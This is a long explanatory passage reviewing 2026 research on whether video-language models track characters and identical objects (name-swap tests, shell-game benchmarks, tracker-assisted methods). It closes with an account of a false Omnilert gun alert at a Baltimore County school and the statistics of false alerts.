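Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Video-LLMs Actually Watch?*, tested whether models depend on the name. Their main test set has 129 questions about 20 episodes of *The Big Bang Theory*, each with five options, one of which is "I don't know". Three small open models received 16 evenly spaced frames per episode, about one every 73 seconds. Gemini 2.5 Flash received the full video but took only some of the tests. The study, published in July 2026, has nine conditions:

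| Condition | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Full episode | Nothing |
| Black frames | Replaced all 16 frames with black ones |
| Chosen frames | Took one frame from each period marked for an outfit change |
| Name swap | Put another main character's name in the question |
| Open-ended | Removed the options and asked for a description |
| Title only | Removed the video and gave the name of the show |
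| Frame count | Used between 8 and 64 frames |
| Extra way to decline | Added "I cannot determine this from the video" |
| Subtitles | Added up to 4,000 characters of dialogue |

The next table gives accuracy in five of them. Guessing among five options would score 20%. The open-ended scores cover 47 to 52 questions per model and include half marks.

| Model | Full episode | Black frames | Subtitles added | Chosen frames | Open-ended |
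|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 23.3% | 16.3% | 20.9% | 23.3% | 2.9% |
| InternVL2-8B | 38.0% | 18.6% | 35.7% | 34.1% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37.2% | 25.6% | 36.4% | 34.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.2% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 49.0% |

InternVL2 used the video: it answered 31 questions correctly only with the real frames and 6 only with black frames. Memory of the show alone doesn't explain its results, since it scored 17.8% when given just the title, question and options. LLaVA scored 23.3%, which is too close to the 20% expected from guessing to show that it did better.

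### What happens when the name changes

For the name swap, Al-Ratrout and colleagues replaced the character in the question with another randomly chosen member of the main cast and kept the video and answer options the same. They counted how often the model chose a different option. The models ran without random sampling, so the changes should come from the name rather than from variation between runs. Each show had 124 pairs of questions.

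| Model | *The Big Bang Theory* | *Friends* | *Castle* |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 13.7% | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| InternVL2-8B | 26.6% | 12.1% | 9.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.6% | 16.9% | 13.7% |

The models therefore kept the same answer in 69 to 96% of cases, even though the question was now about somebody else. Most of what InternVL2 gained from the video did not depend on whose outfits the question asked about.

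Al-Ratrout and colleagues then divided the *Big Bang Theory* swaps by gender. The percentages imply 59 swaps within a gender and 65 across genders.

| Model | Same gender | Different gender |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 6.8% | 20.0% |
| InternVL2-8B | 11.9% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16.9% | 43.1% |

Sheldon and Howard wear different clothes, so a model that recognised individuals would have good reason to change its answer when Howard replaced Sheldon. None of the three models did so in any of the Sheldon-to-Howard swaps that the researchers list among the least sensitive pairs, whereas replacing Penny with Leonard changed the answer every time. Each of these pairs rests on only about 3 to 12 questions. The pattern is what one would expect from a model that uses gender and little else to tell the names apart.

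Al-Ratrout and colleagues call this a visual cue, but the cue could partly come from the text. If the options describe a dress and a pink cardigan, the name "Howard" fits them poorly whatever the video shows. None of the nine conditions repeats the name swap with black frames, which would separate the two explanations.

The answer options also complicate the test, because after a swap they still list the original character's outfits, and the new character's true sequence may not be among them. A model that followed everyone perfectly would then have to choose "I don't know", while a less strict one might reasonably keep the only sequence that matches anything in the video. A low rate of change shows that the answer seldom depends on the name, which is a problem for a task meant to measure tracking, but it doesn't prove that the model cannot tell Sheldon from Howard.

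A better test would list both characters' true sequences among the options, so that changing the name changes the right answer. That would work like the mug swap described earlier.

### Preferred answer letters

Some answers stayed the same after the name swap simply because the models favoured one option letter. InternVL2 chose E for 42% of the questions, although E was correct for only 24%. Qwen chose E for 36%. LLaVA chose A for either 65% or 70% (the study gives conflicting figures). A name swap can't change an answer that a model gives by default, whether or not it recognises the cast.

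A preference for E also affects accuracy. Always choosing E would have scored 24% on this test, so InternVL2's 38.0% should arguably be compared with 24% instead of 20%.

Such a preference may be for the letter or for its place in the list. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answer through positions A to D and found that some models avoided D, but this could not show whether the letter or the last position was responsible. Relabelling the options while keeping their order would show which it was. *GYROval* (2026) reports that neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning that the options are in random order removes the bias. It recommends asking each question with the options in several orders.

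The size of the effect varies between models. *Senses Wide Shut* (2026) shuffled the six answer options in a test of models that take video and sound. On questions with misleading content, accuracy changed by at most 2 points for five of the eight open models but fell by 11.2 points for Qwen3-Omni. Al-Ratrout and colleagues did not shuffle the options when they swapped names. Shuffling them and comparing the chosen sequences instead of the letters would show how much of the insensitivity to names comes from models defaulting to certain letters.

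### Free answers, dialogue and extra frames

Without options, the open models' scores fell by 18 to 25 points, and none of their 151 answers was fully correct. Gemini's score fell by 12 points, with 14 of 52 answers fully correct. Al-Ratrout and colleagues take the drop as a sign of forced guessing. Most of it is indeed about the size that losing lucky guesses would produce. If a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest among five options, its accuracy is

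$$A = k + \frac{1-k}{5}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{A - 0.2}{0.8}$$

This gives 4% for LLaVA, 22% for Qwen and 52% for Gemini, close to their open-ended scores of 3%, 19% and 49%. Only InternVL2 did much worse than its estimate, scoring 13% against an estimated 23%. The comparison is rough because of the half marks, but it suggests that the open-ended test adds little information about tracking beyond the multiple-choice scores corrected for guessing.

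In 81% of LLaVA's failures and 72% of InternVL2's, the model described outfits that were not in the reference answer. Gemini did this in only 13% of its failures and more often got part of the sequence right. Claude, Anthropic's model, graded the answers. A person who regraded 20 of them disagreed with it only over whether some deserved half marks or none.

Subtitles did not help any model. Al-Ratrout and colleagues conclude that missing dialogue is not the problem, but 4,000 characters of subtitles is only about 700 words, probably a fraction of an episode. Even a complete transcript would be hard to use with one frame every 73 seconds, because there will usually be no frame showing whom a speaker is addressing.

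Choosing the frames instead of spacing them evenly did not raise accuracy on *The Big Bang Theory*, but on *Castle* it raised InternVL2's accuracy from 29.6% to 50.0% and Qwen's from 28.6% to 47.9%. The models' low scores on *Castle* were therefore partly due to the sampling. Episodes of *Castle* last about 41 minutes, so 16 evenly spaced frames are 155 seconds apart and can miss an outfit altogether.

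The result for *The Big Bang Theory* also complicates the study's conclusion that the bottleneck is binding. Frames taken from the right periods should make it easier to find the listed outfits without knowing the character, so accuracy should have risen if binding were the only weakness. The models probably also had trouble recognising the outfits or putting them in order, and their preference for certain letters would have hidden part of any improvement.

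Adding frames gave the clearest evidence that accuracy can improve without stronger binding. Going from 16 frames to 32 raised Qwen's accuracy by about 9 points. Its rate of changed answers after a name swap went from 30.6% to 28.2%, a difference well within the margin of error, so Qwen improved without relying more on the name. At 64 frames its accuracy fell back to 41.9%. The other two models gained little or nothing from extra frames.

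The models also rarely declined when given the option. InternVL2 declined to answer 3.1% of questions, Qwen 11.6% and LLaVA none.

Gemini answered every question correctly for one of the 20 episodes, and no open model did so for any. These results are less bad than they look, because each episode has six or seven questions. A model that gets 61% of questions right would have a perfect score on only about one episode in 20, even if its errors fell at random.

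### Whether stronger models do better

No one has published a name-swap result for a stronger model. Al-Ratrout and colleagues obtained only 23 valid pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash before their budget ran out, and they report no result for those pairs. Any result from so few pairs would have been imprecise. If half the answers had changed, the 95% interval would have run from about 31% to 69%. Tests published later in 2026 examine parts of the same problem.

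Stronger models can often link a name to a face in a short clip. Gui, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *As the Story Unfolds*, drew a coloured box around each face in film clips, marked the subtitles with the speaker's colour, and asked which colour belonged to a named character. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.5% of the time, compared with 29.9% for random choice. The open Qwen3.5-9B scored 61.6%. In 70% of the test questions, another character addresses the person by name, so a model often has to work out who is being spoken to from the editing or the direction of a glance.

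Gemini might have recognised famous characters rather than working out who they were from the clip. Gui and colleagues therefore added 159 questions from four films released after its training data ended, and it still scored 80.5%. This is good evidence that it can match names to people using the clip alone. Names barely affect small open models' answers, but the same should therefore not be assumed of Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, coloured boxes already marked each person across shots, so Gemini did not have to find or track people, which are two of the four steps in the outfit task.

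The boxes also created a shortcut. When the researchers trained a small model on the task, it could learn to link the main character with red, the most common colour in the training data. They prevented this by shuffling the colours.

Models still have trouble recognising a person who has changed clothes. *I Seek You in Videos* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on videos averaging 50 seconds, each paired with a photograph of a person and a question about that person. When the person had a different outfit or was in a new place, people scored 95.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.9% and GPT-5.2 37.6%. Both models received 32 frames of each video. In some photographs, an image editor had changed the clothes but kept the background, so a model could sometimes have matched the setting instead of the person.

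Gao and colleagues also found signs that some models did not use the photograph. VideoLLaMA3-7B answered 37.3% of all the questions correctly, but only 3.3% when a response also had to describe the person in the photograph. Part of that gap may come from responses that did not follow the required format. Swapping the photograph while keeping the video and question the same would directly test whether a model uses the photograph.

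Whole films are harder still. Gui and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to name the characters in full-length films and give times when their faces were clearly visible. Among each film's five most important characters, it got both the name and the face right for 44.0%. Some of the errors may come from wrong times rather than wrong identities, because the scoring took the faces from the times Gemini gave.

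The researchers' own system recovered 63.0%, using a separate record for each character:

1. It compares each new face with the average face embedding in every existing record. If none is close enough, it compares the voice, and if that fails too, it starts a new record.
2. When the dialogue contains a name, a trained model links it to one of the visible faces, which counts as a vote for that name in the face's record.
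3. The name with the most votes becomes the character's name, including for scenes before anyone had said it. In the film *Juno*, the main character appears in the first shot but nobody names her for seven minutes.

This matching does not use clothing, so a new outfit should not prevent a match as long as the face or voice is clear. *CAM* (2026) instead instructs a model to match unnamed characters to a list of written descriptions of how characters look. Gui and colleagues object that written descriptions fail when characters look alike or change costume. Their own system did worse on films with many minor characters, such as *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire*, where the extra faces disrupted the grouping.

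Another option is to give the model the link from the start. For one test in *LF-VideoQA* (Shaar, Thymes and colleagues, 2026), the researchers labelled film characters by name before a vision-language model described each ten-second stretch. The model then doesn't have to do the second and third steps, so a good score would reflect its understanding of the story but not its ability to follow a person.

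## Following one of several identical objects

A system that loses sight of Leonard can find him again by his face or voice. But suppose someone hides a ball under one of three identical cups and shuffles them. The cups have no marks like the chip that identified my mug, so a photograph taken afterwards would look the same wherever the ball was. The only evidence is the path each cup took, so the viewer has to follow the right cup without a break from the moment the ball disappears.

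### Three cups and three swaps

Suppose the ball starts under the left cup.

| Swap | Cups that trade places | Where the ball is afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left and middle | Middle |
| 2 | Middle and right | Right |
| 3 | Left and middle | Right |

A viewer who misses the first swap will think the ball is still on the left after the second swap and in the middle after the third. The order of the swaps also matters, because the ball would end up on the left if the first two happened in the opposite order.

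Following a cup also requires knowing which cup in each new frame is which cup from the last one. Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, give a condition that guarantees this:

$$2d < \Delta$$

Here $d$ is the farthest any object moves between consecutive frames, and $\Delta$ is the smallest distance between any two objects. If cups are always at least 10 cm apart and move at most 4 cm between frames, then in the next frame each cup is within 4 cm of its old position and every other cup is at least 6 cm from that position. The cup nearest the old position is therefore always the right one. At half the frame rate, a cup could move 8 cm between frames, and a different cup could be only 2 cm from the first cup's old position.

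### Models on VET-Bench

Liu and Lee published VET-Bench in March 2026 to test whether vision-language models can follow one of several identical objects. It has 50 computer-generated videos of the cup game and 50 of a card game, in which a queen is turned face down and moved among two other cards. Each video has three objects and five swaps and lasts about 12 seconds. After the opening, no single frame shows where the ball or queen is, and no arrows mark the swaps.

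Every existing model tested, including Google's Gemini-3-Pro, scored close to chance (33%). When the cups did not move, most models were nearly always right. A single swap lowered accuracy sharply, and with more swaps it soon fell to chance. The models also guessed when there were only two cups, although the viewer then only needs to know whether the number of swaps is odd or even.

The written answers show how some of the models failed. Kimi-K2.5 said that the cups had returned to their original positions and concluded that the ball had not moved. The same three positions were occupied, but the cups had changed places. Gemini-3-Pro listed each swap with its time and followed the ball through the list correctly, but some of the listed swaps had not happened. It apparently had more trouble detecting the swaps than reasoning about them. Results on an older benchmark, VideoReasonBench, also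 suggest that detecting swaps is the harder part. Its videos mark each swap with an arrow, and Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 56% on it but near chance on VET-Bench.

Some models may have received too few frames. Each swap takes two seconds, and Liu and Lee consider one frame per second enough. That rate fails their own condition, because a cup that reaches its neighbour's place in two steps must cover at least half the distance in one of them, which makes $2d$ at least as large as the gap between the cups. A viewer could still follow the cups by assuming that two cups that leave their places always trade them. But a shortage of frames is unlikely to be the main problem. In *Ask About the Right Moment*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the open model Qwen3-VL-8B 16 frames per second, and it still scored only 24% on the cups and 30% on the cards.

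### An audit of real cup games

The Perception Test, an older benchmark of real recordings, includes cup games too. Liu and Lee found 189 of them among its 3,525 test videos. In some, the cups were transparent or looked different from one another, and at least two recordings ended with someone lifting the cups. A model could find the hidden object in these videos from a single frame, without tracking the cups. Removing these videos left 107 questions, and keeping only games with three cups and at least one swap left 65.

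Gemini-3-Pro scored 80% on the full dataset, 36.4% on the 107 questions and 30.8% on the 65 questions. Guessing on 65 such questions would usually give between 22% and 45%, and the other four models in the comparison also scored within that range.

The fall from 80% to 31% probably overstates the effect of the shortcuts. Gemini-3-Pro answered 39 of the 107 remaining questions correctly. Assuming one question per clip, even perfect answers on all 82 removed clips would have given it only 64% on the 189 cup games. The 80% therefore seems to cover the whole Perception Test, most of which does not involve cups. But the model did no better than guessing on the games that require tracking, which was not apparent from its high overall score.

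### When a network needs intermediate steps

Liu and Lee also examined whether a transformer could solve such games in principle. They proved that tracking a fixed number of identical objects is NC<sup>1</sup>-complete if there are at least five.

NC<sup>1</sup> is the class of problems that circuits of simple logic gates can solve with a depth that grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. Depth is the number of gates a signal passes through one after another. Tracking is in this class because a circuit can combine the swaps in pairs. Eight swaps become four combined moves, then two, then one, which takes three rounds, while a thousand swaps take ten rounds.

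"Complete" means that tracking is also as hard as any problem in the class. To show this, Liu and Lee describe how to turn any sequence of swaps among five objects into a video. Deciding whether such a sequence returns every object to its starting position was already known to be NC<sup>1</sup>-complete.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, however long the video is. Earlier work showed that circuits in the class TC<sup>0</sup> can do everything a fixed-depth transformer can. These circuits also have a fixed depth, but each gate can take any number of inputs and check whether enough of them are on. If TC<sup>0</sup> is strictly smaller than NC<sup>1</sup>, as is widely conjectured, no fixed-depth transformer can track five or more identical objects through arbitrarily long videos and give the answer directly. Writing out intermediate steps avoids this limit, because the model runs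 through all its layers again for each piece of text and can start from the last position it wrote down.

AI systems proved several famous conjectures about computation in November 2026, but the ones the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) describes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* do not include the separation of TC<sup>0</sup> from NC<sup>1</sup>.

The theorem does not explain why models fail on VET-Bench, which has only three objects. With two objects, counting the swaps is enough. With three or four, the order of the swaps matters, but a circuit of fixed depth can still do the calculation in a few stages of counting. Five is the smallest number of objects for which the calculation cannot be broken down this way. The theorem also concerns videos of unlimited length. Five swaps can be combined in pairs in only three rounds, and even the small open model Qwen3.5-4B has 32 layers.

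The models more likely failed on short games because they had not learned the procedure. When Liu and Lee trained a small model on 500 cup videos with feedback only on the final answer, it still did no better than guessing after 60 passes through the data. In *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead gave Qwen3.5-4B feedback on the ball's position throughout each training video. It then got every VET-Bench video right without writing any steps.

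The same trained model scored only 37% on cup games with 16 swaps, twice as many as in its training videos of that game. To look for the cause, Ye and colleagues used a related three-cup game that shows each swap as one image, and trained simple classifiers to read the ball's position from each layer. For every two additional swaps, the position first became readable about one attention layer later. The model has eight attention layers, and after about ten swaps none was left. So a model can run out of layers in practice with three cups, even though the theory allows a way to avoid this.

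Ye and colleagues then changed the network so that each attention layer reads its own earlier outputs as well as its inputs. A layer can then update the ball's position after each swap without passing the result to a deeper layer. The modified model, RecurrentVLM, scored 91% on the 16-swap cup games and 99% on the related game with 50 swaps, though it had trained on at most 30. It still needed feedback on the ball's position during training, without which it stayed at chance. RecurrentVLM keeps the latest state but loses some detail about earlier moments, and it scored lower than the ordinary model after the same training, by 1.8 points on general video questions and 7.7 points on questions about the order of events.

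### Writing down the path

Liu and Lee's remedy is to have the model write down the object's coordinates at half-second intervals before answering, which requires no change to the network's design. They chose Molmo2, an open model that can already produce such a path when a user tells it to track something. When a user asks where the queen ends up, however, Molmo2 names a position without writing out the path first, and its accuracy is about the same as chance.

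To connect the two abilities, the researchers fine-tuned Molmo2 on 300 short texts without video. Each text contained an artificial path and the answer that follows from its last point. In one example, the queen's horizontal position goes from 745 at the start to 247 after 12 seconds, on a scale from 0 to 1,000, so the answer is "left". The training corrected only the answer, not the path, so that the model would keep its tracking ability. Training took three minutes on one graphics processor.

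Accuracy on VET-Bench rose to 91%. In most of the remaining errors, the written path jumped from one object to an identical one. Liu and Lee think the method works because it ties an exact position to an exact time, whereas a phrase such as "the left cup swaps with the middle cup" leaves both vague. They may be right, but Molmo2 had also been trained extensively in tracking, so comparing it with Gemini-3-Pro does not isolate the effect of the written format.

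The method has not carried over to real recordings. Yang and colleagues ran the fine-tuned model on the 107 real cup questions, and it scored 32.7%. In some videos, the model may have followed the right cup but named its position incorrectly. The correct answers count positions from the left of the person moving the cups, who faces the camera in 73 of the 107 videos. In those videos, the person's left is the camera's right, and the training texts did not teach the model to reverse the two.

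### Identifying the object once and tracking it

Track, Then Bind, which Yang and colleagues published in October 2026, divides the work between a vision-language model and a tracking program. The model can recognise a queen or a ball but loses it in the shuffle. The tracker can follow a shape through the shuffle but does not know which shape the question is about. The system works in five steps:

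1. The vision-language model reads the question, watches the video and lists the target and the objects that might hide it or be confused with it.
2. It draws boxes around these objects in a few frames. The tracker, SAM 2.1, follows each object through the video under its own number.
3. The system looks for a moment when the target can be identified, such as while the queen is face up or just as a cup covers the ball. If it finds none, it uses the whole video in the next step.
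4. The vision-language model sees this clip with the numbers drawn on it and identifies the target's number. For a hidden ball, the question is which cup it is under right after it disappears.
5. The system states in words where that numbered object ends up, and the model answers from this text without seeing the video again.

The fourth step is a form of identity binding, like linking a name to a face in a film. In one real video, a lime was visible under the middle of three mugs before a person shuffled them. When asked directly where the lime was, Qwen3-VL-8B answered that it was still in the middle. In Track, Then Bind, the same model only had to say which mug covered the lime at first. It chose mug 2, and the system got the final position from mug 2's track.

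With Qwen3-VL-8B, the system solved every VET-Bench video and raised accuracy on the real cup games from 33.6% to 51.4%. The system requires no training, though Yang and colleagues chose its settings using other cup games from the Perception Test and card videos from VET-Bench's generator.

They also tested which steps matter. When they kept the numbered tracks but asked the model where the ball was at the end, accuracy on the VET-Bench cups fell from 100% to 28%. When they gave the model the correct text about the final position but also showed it the video again, accuracy was only 38%. The model evidently relied on its faulty reading of the shuffle over the correct text.

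The tracker also needs a high enough frame rate. The system answered all 56 of the card videos used for development correctly when it tracked at 30 frames per second, but only 21 at 10. The identical cards crossed too quickly for the slower rate, which is the kind of ambiguity that Liu and Lee's condition rules out.

Shuffling is only one of the difficulties in real cup games. In the 27 games without a swap, the system with Qwen3-VL-8B answered only 55.6% correctly. Across all 107 games it made 52 errors. Seven came from confusing the person's left with the camera's, and 38 from choosing the wrong cup at the start or from faults in the tracks. Yang and colleagues checked these 38 by hand and found that the chosen track never moved to another cup. Sometimes the tracker lost a different cup, which made the count from the left wrong.

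### Where models stand in late 2026

The table gives Yang and colleagues' results for five models, each answering directly and as part of Track, Then Bind. The last two columns cover TOC-Bench, a wider test described below.

| Model | VET-Bench cups | VET-Bench cards | Real cups | Real cups, with tracker | TOC-Bench | TOC-Bench, with tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28.0% | 28.0% | 33.6% | 51.4% | 25.1% | 43.0% |
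| Qwen3-VL-32B | 32.0% | 38.0% | 35.5% | 52.3% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 36.0% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 48.6% | 40.0% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.0% | 96.0% | 68.2% | 61.7% | 47.6% | 49.2% |
| GPT-6.1 | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 71.0% | 52.5% | 57.7% |

Open models from eight families, including one with 397 billion parameters, scored between 22% and 40% on VET-Bench without special training or outside tools. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 solved it completely. The videos were public before GPT-6.1's training, so it might have memorised some answers, but two checks make this unlikely. It was right on all 56 of the unreleased card videos. When Yang and colleagues mirrored the videos of real cup games, which changes many of the answers, its accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 92.2% on the originals.

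On real cup games, the tracker helps the open models in the table but lowers GPT-6.1's accuracy by 21.5 points, because GPT-6.1 can follow the cups more reliably by itself. Of the 31 errors GPT-6.1 made with the tracker, 26 involved the tracks or the choice of cup.

The strong results depend on the model reasoning before it answers. Ye and colleagues found that GPT-6 Sol, a related OpenAI model, scored 30% on the VET-Bench cups and 26% on the cards when it had to answer immediately, but 84% and 92% when it could reason first. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 96% and 100% with reasoning. On cup games with 16 swaps, GPT-6 Sol scored 78% and Claude scored 34%.

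Longer games give a model more chances to go wrong. If every swap carries the same risk of error, and an error is equally likely to lead to either wrong cup, accuracy after $n$ swaps is

$$A_n = \frac{1}{3} + \frac{2}{3}\lambda^n$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 for a model that never errs and 0 for one that guesses at each swap. The five-swap scores would then predict 61% for GPT-6 Sol and 88% for Claude after 16 swaps. GPT-6 Sol did better than this, so its errors may not have been spread evenly over the swaps. Claude did so much worse that accumulated mistakes cannot be the only reason. It may have taken in the longer videos at a lower frame rate or kept a less careful record of them, but Ye and colleagues don't test either possibility.

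### Counting and ordering what happens to an object

*TOC-Bench* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can keep track of what happens to an object in everyday video. A question may ask how often a mug went out of view, whether it left the picture or something covered it, or which of two objects disappeared first. The benchmark has 2,323 questions about 1,951 real videos, which last 29 seconds on average. The researchers removed the 61% of candidate questions that a model could answer from the text alone, from a single frame or from shuffled frames, and people then checked a sample of the rest.

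People scored 89.3%, while GPT-5.5, the best model in the original study, scored 47.1%. GPT-5.5 did worst at counting events, where it scored 18.3%, below the 25% expected from guessing and the 84.0% people scored. It put events in the right order 24.8% of the time, compared with 80.0% for people. Part of the gap may exist because the models received 32 frames per video, about one every 0.9 seconds, and a brief disappearance can fall between two frames.

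Yang and colleagues found that almost none of the questions require telling look-alikes apart, so GPT-6.1's score of 52.5%, measured on about four-fifths of the questions, doesn't mean that it confuses identical objects. One small group of questions tests whether a model can tell if an object that reappears is the same one as before, but the scores are hard to interpret. Five small open models scored 100% on this group, a model that saw only one frame scored 87%, and another scored 0%. These scores would make sense if nearly all the questions in the group had the same answer and most models gave it by default.

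Track, Then Bind uses its tracks to list when each object in a TOC-Bench video was visible, partly hidden or gone, and adds this timeline to the question. The timeline raised GPT-6.1's score by 5.2 points and Qwen3-VL-8B's by 17.9. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy at counting events rose from 13.3% to 29.0%, which is only slightly above chance. Some of the overall gain may arise because Chen and colleagues derived the benchmark's correct answers from the output of SAM 3, a newer version of the SAM 2.1 tracker used for the timeline. The two versions probably distinguish "hidden" from "gone" in much the same way.

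## False gun alerts and false face matches in police work

The researchers who made the cup videos knew where the ball was, so they could count every mistake. But when a camera system reports a gun or a face search produces a name, police and school staff have to decide what to do before they know whether the result is correct.

### The alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, while they waited for a ride home from football practice. The school district runs Omnilert, a program that searches security-camera images for guns, and the program flagged Allen as possibly holding one.

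Staff at the company, also called Omnilert, looked at the image first. Spokesperson Blake Mitchell told The Banner, a Maryland news outlet, that it closely resembled a gun in someone's hand, so staff "verified" it and sent it to the district with a short video and the camera's location. The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

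| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert to the district |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a school safety facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's resource officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer arrives, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon |

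The district's reviewers recognised the mistake within about two minutes, but police still came 17 minutes after the cancellation and found no gun. Body-camera footage shows officers approaching with guns drawn and handcuffing the students, according to WCBM's *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company after bag of chips* (2026).

*School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarises the account the students gave in their later lawsuit. Eight officers arrived in at least six cars, ordered all four boys onto their knees and searched them. One officer said, "It's the Omnilert." Another told the students that running away would have been "a real problem".

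### What the inspector general found

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education published the findings of its investigation in November 2025. The principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image, The Banner reports. The principal noticed the cancellation only after trying to reach safety staff and speaking to the police, who by then had cleared the school grounds. The investigators found that zooming in on a phone could make a user miss the cancellation message.

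Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The district told investigators that it had trained administrators in person before switching the system on, but the investigators could not confirm this without attendance logs. According to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the inspector general also found that the district loses control of an alert once police are involved. The recommendations were to review how many people receive alerts, use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train executive staff and county police twice a year.

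The district accepted the recommendations and said it had already retrained its administrators. Its spokesperson had first said that the principal followed protocol, then clarified that administrators should deal directly with the central security office. Superintendent Myriam Rogers said the program "did what it was supposed to do", as Government Technology reported. Omnilert told CNN that the process "functioned as intended" (Tsui and Sottile, in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*). That fairly describes the district's reviewers, who cancelled the alert quickly, but not the process as a whole, because Omnilert's reviewers passed the image on and the cancellation did not stop the police.

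### What the students allege

Allen and the other three students sued on 17 November 2026. The defendants are Omnilert, the county, its board of education, and individual school and police officials. Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, a page by the organisation that helps represent the students, sets out their main claims:

- Omnilert was negligent, and its reviewers missed the error.
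- The principal sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original alert without checking whether it was still active.
- School officials had no adequate procedures to stop an armed response to a false alert.
- The police stopped and searched the students unlawfully.

No court has ruled on these allegations. The timeline and the inspector general's findings support parts of the second and third claims, but they do not settle whether anyone was legally negligent or whether the searches were unlawful. The students want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using such systems until they have proper procedures for checking alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff.

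Omnilert apologized in response to the lawsuit, saying that what the students went through "should not have happened". But it defended sending anything that might be a firearm to trained people, "because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". The district declined to comment on the suit. In 2025 the county police had said that their officers responded appropriately to the information they had.

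### What the software reacted to

Investigators attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand, and the inspector general rejected the popular account that the software simply mistook a bag of crisps for a gun. Allen was holding something near his hip or pocket that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, at a slight angle. Matthews (2026) reports in *What is Omnilalert?* that the inspector general also cited the object's reflective properties. Mitchell blamed the lighting, the colour of the bag and the way Allen held it. Police showed Allen the image, and he said it looked like a bag of chips.

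Most of these explanations involve the hand, which is plausible. The way a person's hand is positioned when holding a gun is a useful cue, but people also hold phones, keys and snacks that way. The Gemini model that mistook a lamp for a second gun made a similar error.

Neither Omnilert nor the investigators have described an experiment that separates the effect of the object from that of the hand's position. Omnilert could paste a phone or a wallet into the same hand, and paste the same bag into a hand in a different position. If the system still raised an alert for the phone or wallet but not for the bag in the new position, the hand's position would be the main cause. Outsiders cannot run this test because Omnilert has not shared the image, citing its privacy policy.

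The inspector general also investigated complaints that the software targeted students of colour and found no evidence of bias, reasoning that the software analyses moving objects, not anyone's race or gender. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes race played a part, and asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students.

The inspector general's argument is incomplete because a detector can react to skin colour without a race label, since the contrast between a hand and a dark object depends partly on the skin. Comparing false-alert rates for people with lighter and darker skin would test this, but neither The Banner nor WMAR mentions such a comparison.

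### Why nearly all gun alerts are false

Guns are so rare in schools that even a very accurate detector will produce mostly false alerts. Here is an illustration with round numbers, which are not the district's actual results. A district has 7,000 cameras, each of which gives one false alert a year. Two real guns appear in front of the cameras during the year, and the detector catches 90% of such guns, or 1.8 on average. The share of alerts that are right is

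$$\frac{0.9 \times 2}{0.9 \times 2 + 7{,}000} = \frac{1.8}{7{,}001.8} \approx 0.03\%$$

That is one real gun for about every 3,900 false alerts. Even a detector that found both guns would be right in only 0.03% of its alerts. For half of the alerts to be right, each camera could give a false alert only about once in 3,900 years. Yet one false alert a year is already a low error rate, about one in 31.5 million images if the software checks one image per second.

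A high score for one image doesn't solve the problem either. The students allege that the software put the probability of a gun at 90%. Suppose that half of the objects in its training pictures were guns and that its scores were accurate for such pictures. A score of 90% would then mean that the image was nine times as likely to come from a gun as from something else. If only one in a thousand of the objects it examines in a real school is a gun, the calculation used earlier for the ball on the baseball field gives

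$$\frac{1}{999} \times 9 = \frac{1}{111}$$

so the chance that the object is a gun is about 0.9%. Nobody has published how Omnilert calculates its scores, so this shows only why a score of 90% need not mean that nine in ten such alerts are right.

According to the inspector general's figures for Baltimore County, Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software first flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required staff to notify the police. If both figures cover the same period, fewer than four in every 10,000 initial flags required a call to the police.

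The students' lawyers describe more than 99% of the district's alerts as false positives. Matthews objects that this goes further than the inspector general did, since some alerts involved replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look. The objection is reasonable, because a school may well want to know about a realistic toy, but it also means the published figures don't give the detector's error rate. The number of cameras is also uncertain, since the district says it has over 7,000 and the inspector general counted 9,500.

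False alerts continued after Kenwood. According to the AI Incident Database, Parkville High School, in the same district, moved its students on 7 November 2025 after an AI system reported a possible gun, and police found no threat.

Missing a real gun can be far worse than raising a false alert. Antioch High School in Nashville also used Omnilert when a 17-year-old shot and killed a fellow student there in January 2025. A student injured in the attack sued the company in May 2026, alleging that the system was running but failed to detect the handgun before the shooting began. The student also alleges that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and visibility limit detection. No court has established these claims.

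### What human review changes

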